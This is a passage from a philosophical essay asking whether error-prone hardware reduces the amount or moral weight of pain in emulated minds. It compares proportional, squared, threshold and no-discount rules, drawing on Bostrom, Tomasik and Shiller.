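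That answer keeps the total amount of experience the same, but it makes the amount depend on energy. Each half of Bostrom's wire also carries only part of the original current until someone adjusts the power supply, and he treats the strength of the current as irrelevant to the computation. If the amount of pain did depend on energy, an efficient chip would produce less migraine pain than a wasteful one running the same program, even if neither ever made an error.

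## Whether error rates should reduce moral weight

If less reliable hardware produces a smaller quantity of pain, that pain might also count for less morally. The simplest such rule is a proportional discount, which weights an emulated mind's welfare by its degree of implementation. A migraine on a computer of degree 0.5 would be half as bad as the same migraine on a computer of degree 1, so two patients on the first computer would count as much as one on the second.

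### The argument for a proportional discount

Four premises lead to this rule:

1. A system can implement a computation to any degree between 0 and 1.
2. The more nearly a system implements the computation for an experience, the greater the quantity of that experience.
3. The quantity rises in a straight line, so a system of degree 0.5 produces half as much experience as a system of degree 1.
4. The value of an experience, good or bad, is proportional to its quantity.

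Nobody seems to have defended this whole argument in print. Bostrom argues for something like the first two premises and says that the fractional number of minds in a system might one day matter ethically, but he doesn't say how much a fraction of a mind should count. Brian Tomasik would let a system's reliability affect how much it matters, but only as one factor among several. In *Is brain size morally relevant*, on the website Reducing Suffering, he quotes Paul Almond, who thinks that a mind has more value if it runs on more redundant hardware, such as a computer with thicker wires. That is close to endorsing a discount, but it concerns redundancy rather than reliability. Almond would value the computer with thicker wires more even if neither computer ever made errors and both therefore had the same degree of implementation.

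It is fairly safe to assume that implementation has degrees. Chalmers's definition doesn't specify how reliable a system must be, and we can score how well a noisy machine implements a target computation once we have chosen that computation and a level at which to count errors.

The link between implementation and quantity of experience is weaker. It rests on Bostrom's series of increasingly unreliable gates, and anyone who believes in a hidden cut-off, or thinks that only activity matters, can reject it. Even if Bostrom is right, the link covers only gates with a built-in tendency to err, so two computers with the same error rate could deserve different reductions in moral weight.

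The premise about value is natural for anyone who adds up pleasures and pains. Bostrom holds that half a migraine involves less pain in the same sense that one sufferer involves less pain than two. If so, it is plausibly half as bad. But philosophers haven't settled how to weigh even the more familiar quantities. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda lists as open questions whether to measure a pain's duration by the clock or by how long it feels, and how to weigh the number of subjects who share an experience against the number of experiences.

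### Why a straight line?

The claim that quantity increases linearly has the least support. Bostrom's argument implies at most that the quantity changes smoothly, which is consistent with any increasing function without jumps.

The available measures also give different discounts. For gates that are right 90% of the time, making moral weight proportional to chance-corrected reliability would reduce the weight of the patient's pain by 20%, and making it proportional to mutual information would reduce it by 47%.

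The premise that the quantity of experience varies linearly with the degree of implementation means little until we choose a scale for that degree. If the quantity is the square of some measure, we can call the squared measure the "degree of implementation", and the relationship becomes linear. The premise is then true by definition, but it doesn't help an engineer calculate an amount of pain from an error rate. If we choose the measure first, we need a reason to think that the quantity varies linearly with that measure and not with its square.

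There is one fairly good reason to choose chance-corrected reliability. Suppose a gate has a core that sometimes switches off, leaving the output to a coin toss. The score is then the share of the gate's operations that the core performs. If each of those operations contributes an equal amount of experience and each lucky coin toss contributes none, the amount of experience in an error-free run is proportional to the score.

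But no single operation is an experience. If a stab of pain needs 100 operations in a row from working cores, and working cores perform 98% of operations, only about 13% of the stabs will be intact. The reasoning also applies to gates with cores, whereas Bostrom's fractional experiences come from gates without them.

A related debate is about how a mind's moral weight depends on the number of its parts. *On moral scaling laws* describes the possibility that weight depends on the product of the numbers of parts in different roles. If weight were proportional to that product, halving the number of parts in each of two roles would leave a quarter of the weight. Alternatively, weight might grow more slowly than the number of parts, because each interaction matters less when there are more interactions. Having fewer parts isn't the same as having less reliable ones, but a linear relationship is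 no more obvious a default for reliability than for size.

### Five possible rules

A proportional discount has at least four rivals:

- Weight could follow another increasing function of the degree of implementation, such as its square.
- There could be a threshold, with full weight above a certain degree and none below it.
- An error-free run could count in full, however unreliable the hardware was.
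- Reliability as such could make no difference. Errors would matter only if they changed the life that somebody lived, for example by shortening it or making a pain milder.

The last two rules agree about error-free runs but can differ about runs with errors. Suppose an error makes an emulated patient think of a different song during a migraine but doesn't affect the pain. If only the life lived matters, the migraine still counts in full, whereas the rule about error-free runs does not settle how much it counts.

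Now suppose one room contains ten emulated minds of degree 0.5, and another contains five of degree 1. All fifteen have the same migraine, and for the moment we assume that every run is error-free. If a whole migraine counts as 1, the totals are:

| Rule | Ten minds of degree 0.5 | Five minds of degree 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional discount | 5 | 5 |
| Square of the degree | 2.5 | 5 |
| Square root of the degree | about 7.1 | 5 |
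| Threshold at 0.4 | 10 | 5 |
| Threshold at 0.6 | 0 | 5 |
| No discount for an error-free run | 10 | 5 |
| Discount only for effects on the life lived | 10 | 5 |

Under a proportional discount, someone who could prevent the pain in only one room would have no reason to prefer either. Under most of the other rules, one room matters at least twice as much as the other, but which room matters more depends on the rule. An S-shaped curve can give the same result as the proportional discount here but a different result in other cases. On the curve 3*s*² − 2*s*³, the ten minds total 5, but twenty minds of degree 0.25 would total only about 3.1.

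The assumption that every run is error-free makes a big difference. If we measure the degree of implementation by chance-corrected reliability, a degree of 0.5 means that each gate is right 75% of the time. A thousand operations on such gates would all come out right about once in 10^125 attempts. In practice, the ten computers in the first room would almost certainly produce nonsense, so there would be no migraines whose moral weight we could discount.

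By contrast, hardware good enough to run an emulation would normally have a degree very close to 1. With one error in a trillion operations, the degree is two trillionths below 1. Across a billion emulated minds, a proportional discount would reduce the total moral weight by 0.002 of one mind's weight. So on this measure, the discount would matter only for extraordinarily lucky runs or for computations that can tolerate a great many errors.

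### Half a pain and half a chance of pain

Believing that faulty hardware produces half a migraine can justify different decisions from believing that there is a 50% chance of a whole one, even though the expected pain is the same.

Suppose the technicians would have to give up something worth 0.6 of a migraine to cancel the run. They should go ahead whether they expect a 50% chance of a whole migraine or are certain of half a migraine, because the expected loss is 0.5 of a migraine either way. If they are uncertain, a test that reveals whether the computer will produce a whole migraine or none would let them cancel the run only when it predicts a migraine. This reduces their expected loss from 0.5 to 0.3, so the test is worth up to 0.2 of a migraine. If they already know that there will be exactly half a migraine, the test is worth nothing.

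The difference between these beliefs also matters to anyone averse to risk. If ten computers each produce half a migraine, the total is 5 migraines. But if there is a 50% chance that computers of that kind produce migraines at all, the total is either 10 or 0. Someone who thinks badness rises with the square of the total would score the first case as 25 and the second as 50 on average. Adding more computers wouldn't spread the risk, because either all of them would produce migraines or none would.

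Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, treats hardware details as grounds for uncertainty about whether digital systems are conscious. He suggests that a conscious system might need "integrity", meaning roughly that the physical material behind each of its parts must form a coherent unit. A program's data may occupy different memory cells each time it runs, for example, whereas a brain keeps the same neurons. Computers are also more fragile, since changing one bit of a program can crash it, while making one extra neuron fire usually has little effect on a brain.

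An error rate measures how often a computer's parts go wrong. It doesn't measure fragility, which is how much difference it makes when they do. A fragile computer could run for years without an error.

Shiller is ambivalent about how much most of these features matter. Still, *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness*, his shorter summary, concludes that they should "significantly reduce the probability" most people assign to consciousness in computers of current design. He doesn't argue that such computers would have a smaller quantity of experience.

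Giving a patient half the usual concern is exactly right if they have half a migraine and pain counts by quantity, but it is certain to be wrong if they have either a whole migraine or none. Shiller points out that a compromise based on uncertainty gives a system either less than we owe it or more.

Evidence could in principle settle whether there is a whole migraine or none, but Shiller doubts that we will ever be completely sure. An emulation with the same organisation as a human brain would complain of the pain in the same words whether or not its hardware allowed it to feel anything. A fraction of a migraine would be hard to measure for the same reason, since a patient with half a migraine would describe it exactly as a patient with a whole one would.

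### Noise that never shows

Suppose a laboratory has to emulate a patient in agony for ten minutes, and an engineer proposes to reduce the agony's moral weight by installing noisier gates. By luck, none of the gates errs during the run, so the patient goes through every state of the agony and would describe it in the same terms as with reliable gates. If moral weight is discounted in proportion to the gates' error rate, the engineer has still reduced the harm, but the reduction seems to come only from how the harm is counted.

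A defender of the discount can reply that gates noisy enough to matter almost never complete a long run without an error. On the chance-corrected measure, discounting the pain by 1% requires gates that err once in 200 operations. At that rate, a thousand operations would all come out right less than 1% of the time, and a million about once in 10^2,177 attempts. If the error rate is low enough that a long run has a good chance of containing no errors, the discount is close to zero.

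Someone who thinks the quantity of experience falls much more steeply can't give this reply. Suppose we calculate that quantity by multiplying the chance-corrected reliabilities of every operation in the run. If there are a trillion operations and the engineer raises the error rate from practically zero to one in a trillion, there is a 37% chance that no errors will occur. Even then, the higher error rate would remove about 86% of the agony.

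A defender who follows Bostrom can also refuse to count noise that someone adds to a working gate. If the engineer attaches a chance device that never fires, the gate's reliable core still performs the whole computation, so the agony is not reduced. Only gates with no reliable core would reduce it. If the engineer uses such gates, the defender can say that there really is less agony, and that using them is no more of a trick than running one copy of the patient instead of two.

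Shiller suggests a change to an emulation's hardware that resembles the engineer's offer. A programmer could encrypt the numbers in the parts of an emulated brain that process pain and decrypt them only at the last possible moment, inside the processor. The emulation would do the same calculations, but its stored data would no longer have an orderly relation to the activity it represents. If that orderly relation matters for consciousness, the emulation might be less likely to feel pain, while the rest of its conscious life continued.

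This encryption is meant to reduce the probability of suffering, not its amount. If encryption turns out to make no difference to experience, the patient will suffer in full. A laboratory that runs the computation for agony because it has encrypted the data is therefore risking someone else's pain, even if the risk is reasonable.

### Two identical runs of agony

Suppose two computers run the same mind through ten minutes of agony and pass through exactly the same states, but only the first could easily have failed. It is hard to believe that the mind on the first computer deserves less sympathy because of failures that never happened.

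Shiller's thought experiment sharpens this intuition. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* describes a person standing next to a bomb that would vaporise their brain. The bomb has a high chance of exploding every millisecond but, by luck, never does. The person is surely conscious, even though each of their neurons is far more likely to turn to vapour than to function normally.

Suppose a bystander with a headache is near a bomb that has a 90% chance of exploding each millisecond. Normal activity in the bystander's brain then has only a 10% chance of continuing for another millisecond. A discount based on those probabilities would remove most of the headache's moral weight. Disarming the bomb would then make the headache count for much more, even though it felt no different.

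The defender can compare the bomb to a chance device that never switches off a gate's core. As long as the bomb doesn't explode, the bystander's neurons respond to one another as reliably as ever. A gate with a built-in tendency to err has no such separate device, because the uncertainty is in the gate's own response. So the bomb is an objection to discounts based on the overall probability of a wrong step, but not necessarily to a discount for Bostrom's coreless gates.

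It's hard to say in general which threats to leave out. Leaving out everything external won't work, because brains depend on outside forces such as pressure. If we leave out only abnormal forces, a person's consciousness may depend on what is normal for other people far away. Shiller also describes a version where the threat is internal, with tiny bombs inside the person's synapses.

*On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* favours a theory based on the causes that actually operate in a brain, regardless of what else might have happened. Its evidence is that people stay conscious in sport, traffic and combat, where danger often changes what their brains are likely to do next without changing what those brains actually do. Bombs in the synapses are much less familiar than these everyday cases, so our intuitions about them deserve less trust.

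If only actual causes matter, both runs of agony count equally, as long as each state caused the next. Someone who thinks error rates reduce moral weight can still reply that the inputs to a very noisy gate hardly cause its output, but this is much less plausible for a gate that is right 99.9% of the time.

### Before and after a run

Before a run on faulty hardware, nobody knows whether it will be error-free. Suppose, unrealistically, that a computer with a degree of implementation of 0.8 has a 40% chance of completing the migraine without an error, and that any error prevents the pain. If an error-free run counts in full, the technicians should expect 0.4 of a migraine before the run and, if it succeeds, conclude that there was a whole one. If an error-free run is discounted in proportion to the degree of implementation, they should expect 0.32 of a migraine before the run and, if it succeeds,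 conclude that there was 0.8 of one.

Reducing moral weight because of error rates may seem to count the same unreliability twice. The technicians expect less pain because errors might prevent it, and then give any pain that does occur less weight because errors might have prevented it. Similarly, a lottery winner doesn't receive less money because the ticket was unlikely to win.

The defender can answer that the 40% is the chance that the right sequence of states will occur, while the 0.8 is how much experience that sequence will contain. A nurse giving an injection might similarly consider both the chance that the syringe will jam and the strength of the drug. This answer makes the discount consistent but gives no reason to accept it, because it assumes that reliability affects the quantity of experience.

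Judgements about blame can also mislead us about moral weight. A technician who starts a run with a one in a billion chance of producing agony may have done little wrong even if the agony occurs, like a careful driver who has an accident. But someone can be almost blameless for a very great harm, so the intuition that nobody should have worried much beforehand is no evidence that there was less agony.

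Suppose an engineer replaces all the faulty gates halfway through a ten-minute migraine, raising the degree of implementation from 0.5 to 1. The patient wouldn't notice any change, but if we apply a proportional discount minute by minute, the run contains as much pain as seven and a half minutes on perfect hardware.

### Many cheap copies

Suppose a company wants to create happy emulated minds, and hardware of degree 0.5 costs a tenth as much as perfect hardware. If moral weight is proportional to degree, the cheaper hardware produces five times as much weighted happiness for the same money. Hardware of degree 0.01 that cost a ten-thousandth as much as perfect hardware would produce 100 times as much. The company might then do the most good by running many machines that are barely better than random.

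If moral weight follows the square of the degree, the hardware of degree 0.5 still provides more moral weight for the money than perfect hardware, but the hardware of degree 0.01 does not. A threshold could exclude both. But if error-free runs count in full, each successful copy in the warehouse has 100 times the moral weight it would have under a proportional discount, so rejecting the discount makes this problem worse.

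Tomasik accepts a similar line of reasoning in conversation notes from Open Philanthropy (2016). In ordinary conversation, we can ignore things that fit a concept very poorly. But if someone is trying to maximise a total, a huge number of poorly fitting things, such as electrons, might make up for how little each one counts.

A defender of the discount can reply that the warehouse would contain hardly any minds. At a degree of 0.01, each gate is right 50.5% of the time, so 1,000 operations would all be right about once in 10^297 attempts. No company could afford enough machines to make a success likely. It could add error correction, for example by having replicas vote, but the corrected computation would then have a degree close to 1 and the hardware would no longer be so cheap.

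Giving some weight to poor copies can be an advantage when counting suffering. If each of a million emulated patients really has a hundredth of a migraine, their pain adds up to 10,000 migraines, and a rule that gave no weight to anyone below a threshold would leave all of it out.

### Equal status, and what we choose to care about

A discount fits easily with moral views that add up experiences. If only the total amount of pain matters, two half-migraines are as bad as one whole migraine, no matter who has them.

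On other views, anyone who is conscious has full moral status. Unreliable hardware might then affect whether there is a patient at all, but it couldn't make a patient matter half as much. According to Reducing Suffering, animal-rights philosophers usually take this sort of view, holding that a mouse's pain deserves as much weight as similar distress in a whale. One argument for equality is that a few active pain neurons could feel like the worst thing in the world to an animal with a tiny brain. By the same reasoning, a patient of degree 0.5 would find a migraine just as overwhelming as anyone else would.

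This view can imply very large moral obligations. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who observes that if insects are sentient and all sentient beings have equal status, we routinely harm trillions of beings who matter as much as we do. Many people would rather conclude that status comes in degrees. A believer in equal status must similarly accept either that lucky runs on gates barely better than random contain moral patients with full status, or that there is a sharp threshold at some higher level of reliability.

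A strict discount also has awkward implications for people. Tomasik raises the worry that if bigger brains mattered more, men might count for slightly more than women, because their brains are slightly larger on average. Similarly, if an illness made someone's neurons noisier without changing how anything felt, a strict discount would give less weight to that person's pain. A defender can reply that any level of noise within the normal human range is good enough for a whole experience. But then reliability makes no difference within that range, so moral weight no longer varies linearly with reliability.

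In an essay on Reducing Suffering, written mostly in 2013, Tomasik suggested that two versions of your brain deserve equal weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. This principle seems to rule out any discount for unreliability, since a migraine patient couldn't tell whether they were running on the faulty computer or the good one. But Tomasik points out that the principle assumes there is a "you" in both cases, and by 2016 he considered it slightly inadequate. A defender of fractional minds can raise the same objection, because they dispute that the faulty computer contains a whole patient.

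Tomasik himself thinks that physical facts alone can't settle how much a system matters. On his view, consciousness is not an extra property that some systems have. It is a concept we apply to physical processes, much as we apply the concept of a table to some pieces of wood. Which computation a system is running also depends partly on how we interpret it. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, he proposes considering every interpretation at once and adding up the results:

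value of the system = Σ V(c) · w

Here *c* is the computation that a given interpretation assigns to the system, V(c) is the moral value of that computation, and *w* is the weight of the interpretation. The weights for any one system add up to 1. An interpretation could get more weight if it is simple, if the system's transitions are reliable, and if the system would also have followed the computation's unused branches.

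This formula doesn't amount to a proportional discount, because the total also depends on the value of the other interpretations. Suppose a migraine has a value of −100, and interpreting the faulty computer as the migraine patient has a weight of 0.6. If the remaining 0.4 goes to interpretations of the computer as meaningless noise with no value, the total is −60. If it goes to interpretations of the computer as a slightly different patient with an equally bad migraine, the total is still −100. Tomasik gives no formula for how reliability should affect the weights. For simplicity, he suggests that weight might halve with each extra bit needed to describe the interpretation, which isn't a linear relationship either.

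Tomasik also doesn't require a system to be able to handle inputs it never receives. He shares Bishop's doubt that deleting a program's unused branches could make it less conscious. He thinks brains that form by chance and last only a moment matter ethically, so he would presumably give some weight to a lucky run on very unreliable hardware.

The closest thing to a proportional rule in his essays is a proposal he says he has heard from others. In his 2013 essay on Reducing Suffering, he describes it as caring about physical processes in proportion to how naturally we can interpret them as the computation we care about. Naturalness isn't the same as a low error rate, since a noisy gate may still have only one natural interpretation.

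If it is partly up to us how much to care, nobody can prove it wrong to weight a mind in proportion to its degree of implementation, or to the square or cube of that degree. Tomasik suggests one constraint, which is that most of us feel obliged to show similar concern for things that differ only trivially. This counts against a sharp threshold, which would treat two almost identical computers completely differently, but it doesn't favour any particular smooth rule.

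Bostrom denies that a convention could settle how much pain there is. A laboratory that saves money by running minds on poor hardware has an obvious motive to discount their moral weight steeply for errors. If Bostrom is right, the laboratory could be mistaken about how much those minds suffer, whereas on Tomasik's view its critics would have to persuade it to care more.
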